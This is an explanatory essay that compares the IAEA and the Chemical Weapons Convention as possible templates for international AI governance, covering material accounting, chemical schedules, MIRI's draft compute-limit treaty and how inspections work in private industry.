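# Is the Chemical Weapons Convention a better template for international AI governance than the IAEA?

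## What are the two models, and who has proposed them for AI?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the civilian nuclear industry to check that nobody is using it to make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for the chemical industry, under a treaty called the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Since 2023, politicians, AI companies and academics have argued over whether the world needs a similar international body for artificial intelligence. Those who name a model usually choose the IAEA. Some governance scholars also look to the CWC, because it covers a large commercial industry whose products are mostly harmless, and the same is broadly true of AI.

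### The IAEA

The IAEA, founded in 1957, began as a modest version of a far more radical idea. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews what AI scholars have taken from nuclear history, describes how scientists and officials, including the physicist Niels Bohr, seriously discussed between 1944 and 1951 handing nuclear technology over to an international organisation. This organisation would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States took its version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

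The agency that did emerge, the IAEA, has no monopoly on anything. It grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and its two jobs, promoting civil nuclear technology and limiting its military use, conflict slightly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency runs. All the members (178 in 2024) sit in a General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes the more important decisions. Thirteen of those seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The Board chooses a Director General by a two-thirds vote, subject to the General Conference's approval, and the Director General runs the staff, including the inspectors.

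The IAEA does most of its inspecting under a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars every other party from having nuclear weapons. Each of those other states declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. IAEA inspectors then visit, compare what they find with the state's accounts, and install seals and cameras. This system is called safeguards. States can also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access.

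Findings go to the IAEA's Board. The agency itself can do little beyond reporting, but if the Board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

The IAEA existed for thirteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now accounts for most of its work, took effect. This history gives some support to people who want to set up an AI inspectorate first and settle the rules later, though in those early years the IAEA could inspect only what individual states agreed to let it inspect.

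### The CWC and the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, created a ban and an inspectorate together. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but it left states free to make and store them. The CWC's 193 members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. These rules apply equally to the great powers, including the United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks.

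The convention has to cover many toxic chemicals that also have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but it was also one of the first gases that armies used on a large scale in the First World War. The convention therefore defines a weapon by its purpose, and it also lists particular chemicals that companies must report.

Each member sets up a National Authority, which deals with the OPCW and makes sure the country's companies obey the ban. The state declares its relevant plants and chemicals, and inspectors from the OPCW's Technical Secretariat in The Hague make routine visits to check the declaration. They can also investigate alleged attacks or, at another member's request, inspect an undeclared site at short notice. An Executive Council of 41 states oversees the work. If a state does not correct a violation, the yearly conference of all members can suspend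 some of its rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or refer a grave case to the Security Council.

The OPCW's designers modelled it on the IAEA, according to Wasil and colleagues, who cite work by Dorn and Rolya from 1993. Both bodies have an assembly of all members, a smaller council with seats for the countries with the most advanced industry, a Director-General in charge of the inspectors, and recourse to the Security Council as a last resort. Because the two are so similar, many objections to one also apply to the other.

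Both models also have inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has 187 parties, nearly as many as the CWC, but its only staff are a support unit of three full-time employees. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification for the treaty's failure to expose a large secret Soviet programme. The lack of inspectors is a large part of why people who want a checkable agreement on AI start from the nuclear and chemical cases.

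The two regimes enforce different rules. The IAEA checks that states do not divert a permitted technology to weapons, and the bargain behind it leaves five powers with their nuclear arsenals. The CWC bans a class of weapon for every party and monitors the civil industry that could make it. An AI regime modeled on the IAEA would let countries train and run powerful models as long as inspectors could confirm that they kept to agreed uses, perhaps with easier terms for the states already ahead. Under one modeled on the CWC, governments would first have to specify which AI systems or uses to ban for everyone, including the United States and China. Inspectors would then check the companies capable of building those systems. Such a ban would probably be harder to agree on but, once in place, harder to call unfair.

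### "An IAEA for AI"

The idea of an IAEA for AI took hold in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published "Governance of superintelligence", a post proposing an international oversight body similar to the IAEA. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was favourable to the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Neither the post nor Guterres set out a detailed design.

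According to Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), proposals for such an agency usually have it set safety standards, monitor whether developers follow them, and ensure that the benefits of advanced AI reach countries that do not build it. Some versions would also have it track advanced chips around the world and verify how they are used, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil adds emergency response to the list. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre shares information during nuclear accidents and lets countries request help, and an AI agency could do something similar.

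One use of the model goes much further. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "island": a single, highly secure international laboratory for research on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has backed a similar "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. As Wasil reads the plan, states would ban such research everywhere else and would need a way to detect violations, for which the IAEA offers a method. But the IAEA does not enforce a ban of this kind. The plan repeats the Baruch Plan's idea of a single body holding the dangerous technology, and its ban, like the CWC's, would bind the great powers along with everyone else. People who say "IAEA for AI" may therefore mean a standard-setter, a chip registry or the enforcement arm of a worldwide ban.

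Academics are more sceptical of the IAEA model than its popularity suggests. Hatz searched for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history and found 43 pieces. Those about international institutions often discuss the IAEA, and most that do also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and changes much faster. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Several authors add that the bombing of Hiroshima left states in broad agreement about the danger, and that nothing has done the same for AI. Many conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake, and several propose hybrids that combine functions of the IAEA, the UN's climate science panel, CERN and the body that sets rules for civil aviation.

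Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that an analogy can be useful without supplying a blueprint. Nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for talking about rivalry and deterrence, shows them what failed, and makes bold proposals respectable, since serious statesmen once considered giving up nuclear weapons. This seems right, but it is a reason to study the IAEA and offers less help to someone drafting a treaty.

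Much less has been written in favour of the CWC. It has nothing like the public following of the "IAEA for AI", and the case for it rests on particular features. Hatz's review mentions it only in passing, as one of several arms control treaties that researchers consult when they think about limits on military AI. This is weak evidence about its merits, because the review covered only work that draws on the nuclear domain and would have left out anyone writing purely about chemical weapons. Wasil and colleagues give the OPCW the same weight as the IAEA, the US-Russian START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention. They compare the purpose, powers, governance and history of violations of each, but don't choose a best model. They take from the OPCW its power to inspect on short notice and its support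 for peaceful chemistry, which gives states a reason to join, and they take a very similar offer of help from the IAEA. Wasil's own essay likewise treats the OPCW as a body of similar structure that ran into similar trouble.

The OPCW also works on AI itself, and published a report on AI in chemistry in March 2026. That work concerns how AI affects chemical weapons and the OPCW's existing job. Whether governments should copy the OPCW's design to control AI is a separate question.

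### The argument at the UN in 2026

In 2026 calls for oversight of AI grew louder but vaguer about which model to follow. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reported that Guterres used the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 July, to appeal for worldwide controls. The next day Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. RIA Novosti reported his remarks under the headline *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) ("Grossi comes out against global control of artificial intelligence"). Grossi argued that algorithms are so complex that nobody can lump together what is happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to manage it.

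Grossi's words are milder than the headline, but he did not offer the IAEA, which he runs, as a template. He doubted that global governance was feasible and asked for a practical approach with some common criteria. He also wanted to work with the leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom. The parallel is a little uneven because Rosatom is a Russian state corporation and most of the leading AI developers are private firms.

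One of several appeals in September came from Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general. In an AFP interview on the 16th, she called for the world to regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (Lrytas, 2026), a Lithuanian account of the same interview, reports that she thought it essential for the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI. She named no agency or treaty, so "like nuclear weapons" could mean the NPT's unequal bargain, cuts in arsenals or something else.

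A day later, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) in TIME magazine. They wrote that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

Within the week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models) and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) listed shared incident reporting among the demands and described the body as UN-backed.

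The United States, the country that matters most, was not interested. Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country flatly opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But the next day the heads of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged UN members to cooperate on safety standards, according to an Associated Press report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).

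In October, in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Better verification might answer his objection, but it wouldn't answer Trump's, which is to international control on principle.

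Guterres, whose term ends at the end of the year, made his most specific request on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for that oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

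The next day he told the Security Council that effective cooperation meant working toward the framework and agreeing on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and that companies must be held accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he listed nuclear energy with aviation and medicine as fields that earned public trust because governments held the makers to account. This is quite different from his 2023 remark about the IAEA. Aviation and medicines regulators routinely test products before people rely on them, whereas the main work of IAEA and OPCW inspectors is to catch states that are making weapons.

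## What in AI could be declared and counted?

Inspectors can only check what states have to report, and the two regimes define this differently. The IAEA measures quantities of nuclear material, wherever it is. The OPCW uses lists of chemicals and a rule about their intended use. An AI treaty could ask states to declare chips, trained models or training runs, and each method would suit some of these better than others.

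### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

Safeguards start with bookkeeping by the plant's operator, who records the nuclear material entering and leaving and regularly takes stock. The opening stock plus receipts and production, minus shipments and measured waste, should equal the closing stock. Any gap is called "material unaccounted for". Plants that handle powders and liquids usually have a small gap, because measurements are imperfect and residue sticks to the pipes, so inspectors need to know how large a gap matters.

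IAEA safeguards use a unit called the significant quantity. The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing and are not critical masses.

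The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These worst-case estimates assume that the state has already built the workshops and tested the other parts of the weapon. Inspectors should detect a theft in about the same time, according to the agency guidance in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, but they can take longer in a state that has satisfied the agency that it is hiding nothing.

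The method depends on the physical fact that removing plutonium from a storeroom leaves less of it there, so a thief has to hide the shortfall. The IAEA's glossary lists ways to do this, including using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are visiting.

### How the CWC decides what to watch

The CWC starts with intent because nobody could weigh the chemical industry's whole output. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

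A rule about intent gives inspectors little to count. The treaty therefore adds three lists, called schedules, and the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have used as weapons, and their close relatives, with little or no peaceful use. Sulfur mustard, or mustard gas, is one.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
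- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene, a First World War gas that is now an ingredient of plastics, is on it.

The annex adds that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. They only tell inspectors where to look.

The CWC's rules are looser for chemicals with more commercial use. A site has to declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it expects to produce more than 30 tonnes in a year, according to UK government (2025) guidance, and inspections start at 200 tonnes, according to NACWC's *Thresholds*, a guide from India's national authority. The CWC also covers some plants because of what they could make, whatever they make now. Inspectors can visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists. The UK government (2016) told companies that such plants are relevant because their equipment is so versatile.

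### From ballpoint ink to mustard gas

Thiodiglycol is used in dyes, inks, textiles, cosmetics and arthritis drugs, according to the OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (1988) reprinted a trade advertisement for the chemical and noted beneath it that thiodiglycol can be turned into mustard gas in one step. While diplomats were still negotiating the CWC, the Pugwash movement of scientists and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI asked fourteen experts to work out how the draft rules would apply to thiodiglycol.

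The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) lists thiodiglycol in part B of Schedule 2 of the final treaty and mustard gas in Schedule 1. The treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the part B thresholds at 1 tonne a year for declaration and 10 tonnes for inspection. Each threshold applies to a plant that exceeded it in any of the last three calendar years or is expected to in the next.

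An ink company that uses 800 kg of thiodiglycol a year files no plant declaration. At 4 tonnes, it has to report its address, the quantities and what the chemical is for, and report the next year's plans at least 60 days before that year begins. At 12 tonnes, it also becomes subject to routine inspection. The finished ink is generally exempt if it contains only a low concentration of the chemical. But if the owner means to turn those 800 kg into mustard gas for use as a weapon, they are already a chemical weapon, regardless of the quantity.

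The 8 kg figure for plutonium is an estimate of how much is dangerous, while the one-tonne figure for thiodiglycol is the amount at which negotiators thought the paperwork was worthwhile.

### Can anyone safeguard software?

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that none of the nuclear method applies to AI. They wrote that nuclear weapons require special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can measure even in tiny amounts. AI is software, which is intangible, useful for almost everything and often free to download. They thought the US Food and Drug Administration and the UN's climate science panel were better models.

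Accounting for quantities of material, as the IAEA does, does not work for trained models. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can be copied like any other file. If someone steals a copy, the original is still there, so the accounts balance and the inspector does not detect the theft. Algorithms are even harder to account for, since a researcher can carry one in their head. The CWC has the same limitation because it also counts physical material.

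The usual reply is to count the hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants a halt to the most dangerous AI research. Its *Summary* accepts that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and proposes controlling the chips used for training. Afina and Lewis themselves noted that training can require supercomputers. Very few firms make the necessary parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around 90% of the most advanced ones, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

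Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate items with serial numbers, while plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes. But chips leave no radioactive dust for an inspector to swab. A chip can also run a chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next without any physical change, whereas a state that wants weapons-grade uranium has to enrich it in a specialised plant. An inspector with a perfect register of chips would therefore know where the computing power is, but not how it is used.

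AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that chips are not like uranium at all. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese firms may in time build their own supply chain, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. The point about algorithms is a more serious objection than the smuggling. Smuggling shows that export bans can be evaded, but under a safeguards system the receiving country would have to account for its chips too.

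Training runs fit the chemical model better. A large run happens at a known place, uses an amount of computing power that the developer can estimate beforehand, and may be harmless or harmful, depending on its purpose. A developer could declare next year's runs much as the ink company declares next year's thiodiglycol. Governments care most about what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would rather limit capabilities and chose to limit computing power only because they can measure it.

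### A worked example: MIRI's draft treaty

That document is MIRI's full draft of a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. It measures hardware in "H100-equivalents", named after a common Nvidia chip, and training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be housed in a declared and monitored facility. States have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with serial numbers where they exist, and must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction. Nearly all of these rules have counterparts in the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material.

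The rules for training have three levels. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are free of oversight. Above that, developers must submit their code, data and an estimate of the computing involved, and wait for approval. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, as is using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an older model further. The limit is low enough to rule out a training run like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

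The limit on chips slows anyone trying to exceed the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s run at half their theoretical speed in low-precision arithmetic, which comes to about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, someone who stays within the chip limit would need a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level that requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, the level at which training is banned. The IAEA similarly pairs a quantity of plutonium with the time needed to make a bomb from it.

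By the same arithmetic, a thousand H100s would finish a banned run in about 12 days, not much longer than the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. One weakness of the rule is that a government could plausibly hide a cluster able to break it within a fortnight. The resulting model would be less alarming than a bomb, because the draft deliberately sets the ban below its own estimate of what is dangerous, but that margin is a guess.

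The draft names precedents for each article:

| Part of the draft | Nuclear and other precedents | CWC precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ban (Article I) | Non-Proliferation Treaty; ban on blinding lasers | None |
| Training limits (IV) | 1974 cap on nuclear test explosions; START warhead limits; 1922 limits on warships | None |
| Chip register (V) | IAEA monitoring of over 700 facilities; START site data | Declaration of 97 weapons factories; US law binding private firms |
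| Chip production and sales (VI) | IAEA supply-chain safeguards; export controls | Limits on transferring weapons and precursors |
| Chip use (VII) | IAEA cameras, sensors and seals; START missile data | None |
| Research limits (VIII–IX) | US atomic secrecy law; interviews under the IAEA's Additional Protocol | None |
| Suspected violations (X) | IAEA confidentiality rules; US-Soviet missile treaties | Short-notice challenge inspections |
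| Disputes (XI) | None | Deadlines for answers; collective remedies |

By this list, the counting comes mostly from nuclear arms control, and the CWC contributes more once somebody doubts the count.

But the draft resembles the CWC more than its citations suggest. Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, while Article IV allows exemptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. The CWC's general purpose criterion works in roughly the same way, with a presumption of guilt and a list of acceptable reasons. The chip rules also cover any sufficiently powerful cluster, including every supercomputer, whether or not it is currently used for AI, just as the CWC covers versatile chemical plants.

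Purpose is harder to judge in AI, though. An ink company with 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol would have to explain why it needs so much. But a developer training a general-purpose model can truthfully say that it is for medicine, customer service and many other uses, even if the same model may also be able to write malware. The purpose test would work for a driving system, but probably not for the models that worry people most.

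### How quickly the thresholds go out of date

Unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, the amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks by two-thirds every year, according to the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At that pace, in a little over four years, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then do in a week what would now take them two years. Single inventions can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of seven.

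Scher and colleagues know this, so their draft also bans research into more efficient training and lets officials lower the thresholds. Without the research ban, they write, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. This is a large concession, because it means that counting chips works only if governments also restrict ideas, which Afina and Lewis said nobody could contain.

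Running a model is getting cheaper too. Estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) of how fast the price of a given level of performance falls range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. Cheaper use does not directly weaken a limit on training, but it does make a model that has escaped control more useful to whoever has it. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

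Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another gap. MIRI's draft counts only the operations that adjust a model's weights. A developer could have a powerful older model write millions of examples, then train a small model on them with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the reporting line. Developers would have many powerful models to choose from. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were free to download. A treaty could add the older model's computing to the small model's total, but inspectors would first have to know which older model the developer had used.

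Renting poses a different problem, because a country can use someone else's chips over the internet, whereas it cannot use enriched uranium in someone else's reactor. The draft lets outsiders rent chips in member states as long as the data centre remains under monitoring, and Scher and colleagues suggest banning such rentals if necessary. A customer could also spread one run across many small clusters, each under the limit of 16. The draft forbids this by counting chips that work together as one cluster. Inspectors might not notice such a split, however, which is partly why the draft also bans research into such methods.

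The thresholds would therefore need frequent revision, and the CWC's record on revising its lists is poor. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, yet no schedule included them in March 2018, when one poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The CWC's members approved additions to Schedule 1 on 27 November 2019, and these took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research. In the 27 months between the attack and that date, the computing needed for a given AI ability would fall about twelvefold at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Their draft would allow much faster revision by letting the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days.

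The general purpose criterion banned Novichoks as chemical weapons even before they were added to the schedules, which only determined what states had to declare. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by combining a broad ban that does not go out of date with a list of thresholds that officials keep adjusting. It would still be harder to enforce, because laboratories could identify the Novichok from samples taken after the attack, but no similar test can show why somebody trained a model.

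## Could inspectors work inside commercial AI companies?

The CWC is an appealing model for AI largely because the OPCW has long inspected private companies. By August 2025 it had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

### A routine visit to a chemical plant

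An ink company that uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, each year is open to routine inspection, which implies no suspicion. The OPCW chooses among plants with Schedule 2 chemicals partly by assessing their risk. It gives them at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit can last up to 96 hours. It picks plants with Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals largely at random, gives them 120 hours' notice, and inspects them for up to one day.

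Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical company deals mostly with its own government. The National Authority forwards the company's declarations, passes on notice of inspections and escorts the inspectors. Britain's authority is part of the energy ministry, whose yearly report to Parliament covers declarations, inspections and licensing (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*).

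At the plant, managers brief the team on the layout and safety rules. The inspectors walk along the production line, look at the stores and compare the company's records with the state's declaration. They check whether the quantities are consistent and whether anyone is making a Schedule 1 chemical. They can take samples but seldom do. The OPCW (2025) reported sampling at only 6 of its 200 industry inspections in 2024.

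Companies worry that inspectors will learn their recipes. In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the Australian defence scientist Robert Mathews writes that inspectors can address this by using "blinded" analysers, whose software reports only whether chemicals relevant to the treaty are present. He also notes that in 2002 OPCW staff reported three minor breaches of confidentiality procedures and no leak of confidential information.

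How often a company sees an inspector depends on what it handles:

| Type of site | Open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspected in 2024 | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 (18%) | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 (3%) | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 8 |

At that rate, a plant in the last row would wait about 32 years between visits. The OPCW carried out 241 inspections each year before the pandemic and 200 in 2025. It plans 210 for 2026, but its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warned that rising travel costs and poor security might make even that impossible.

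Inspectors found mostly clerical problems on their 2024 visits. Eleven visits raised issues that needed further attention, 108 led to requests for fuller declarations, and three were to plants that turned out not to qualify for inspection. Trade figures were worse, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that members declared for 2023, according to the OPCW. A register of AI chips that relied on buyers and sellers to report each sale would probably contain similar errors, and inspectors would have to distinguish smuggling from those errors.

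### The inspection that nobody has requested

The CWC allows challenge inspections in cases of serious suspicion, and MIRI's draft AI treaty copies this mechanism. Any CWC member can demand one at any site in another member's territory. In its request, it names the site, the rule in question and the grounds for suspicion. The accused government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country and has no right to refuse.

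The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, so a member that abstains or is absent in effect votes for the inspection.

The next steps are slower. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, describes them in Thakur and Haru. The government can dispute the site's boundary and keep the inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they arrive, which gives it about five days' warning in all. Meanwhile, the inspectors can log vehicles leaving the site and take samples of air, soil and water in a 50-metre strip around it. Asada cites experts who think five days is too short to clean a reaction vessel so well that modern instruments find nothing.

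Once inspectors are inside a site, the Convention gives them "managed access". The hosts may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. They must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what they hid does not involve a violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover.

In 1992, some observers expected three or four requests a year for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW paper, there had been none by October 2025. Inspectors have so far only practised challenge inspections in exercises.

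Members have suspected each other of violations. In 2003 the United States told a CWC conference that it believed Iran held blister, blood and choking agents, but it did not ask for an inspection. Asada suggests several reasons. If inspectors found nothing, they would seem to have cleared Iran, and the United States would then struggle to justify acting alone. The request might also have exposed American intelligence sources, and Iran could have demanded an inspection in return.

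American law would have made a return visit awkward. The 1998 act that implements the CWC lets the president deny an inspection of any US facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception, so a president who used this power would violate the treaty. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it also insisted that samples taken in the United States not go to foreign laboratories. The OPCW would therefore have to rely on American laboratories to analyse evidence against the United States.

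The US Constitution adds another limit, since the Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only as much access as a country's constitution allows, so a company that refuses entry could delay inspectors while officials seek a warrant.

The CWC's members also disagree about whether challenge inspections should be routine. Britain wanted them held regularly, arguing that the power to request one would not deter violations if it was never used. India replied that entering another's house should not be a casual or routine activity. No member has requested a challenge inspection in nearly three decades, so the first request would look like a very grave accusation, which makes it even harder to make.

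### Access without an accusation

The IAEA has a less confrontational way to get into undeclared sites, which it developed after an embarrassing failure. In 1991 it discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme in undeclared buildings. Its inspectors had been visiting other buildings at the same complex, but routine inspections only checked what Iraq had declared.

The IAEA already had the power to request a "special inspection" when a state's information was not enough. Like a challenge inspection, a special inspection implies an accusation, and North Korea refused one in 1993. The Additional Protocol of 1997 therefore created "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can do this without alleging a violation or receiving a complaint from another government.

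The IAEA has used this power in Iran. After putting questions to the country in 2019, inspectors visited three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all of them, according to an IAEA (2025) report. OPCW staff cannot begin such an inquiry. When OPCW members traded allegations about chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told them in March 2026 that the secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative", according to the OPCW record of the speech.

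Complementary access has gaps too. According to IAEA figures, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards in 2024 had no Additional Protocol in force. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, safeguards applied only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements.

In 1989 Britain proposed that the CWC include similar "ad hoc" inspections, which would not require an allegation. Developing countries rejected the idea because they thought it was too close to a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors in their factories. South Africa raised a similar idea in 2000. Suspicions about AI will often be vague, so the IAEA's version looks much more useful for AI than the CWC's challenge inspections, which are a stronger power but which nobody invokes.

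The IAEA also relies more on equipment than the OPCW does. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to a video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is about 15 times the number of OPCW industry inspections, even though the IAEA visited just over 1,300 locations in 2024, while more than 5,000 chemical sites were open to OPCW inspection.

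### Why chemical companies went along

Chemical companies helped shape the rules. In the late 1980s, governments and firms held trial inspections at working plants. The trials showed managers what inspectors would ask for and gave negotiators evidence about how to protect trade secrets. The main American chemical industry association later lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty.

The companies also had commercial reasons to support the CWC. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so American exporters would have lost customers if their government had stayed out. No reputable manufacturer wanted to be associated with poison gas. The burden was also bearable, because inspectors would rarely visit most plants and the chemicals of most concern were a small part of the business.

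Industry and governments can resist inspections when the harms seem to outweigh the benefits. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues cite concern about proprietary information, and they also quote the American ambassador's objection that cheats could still hide their work in undeclared facilities. Inspections are hard to defend if they expose honest companies' secrets without catching violators.

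### What would inspectors look at in an AI company?

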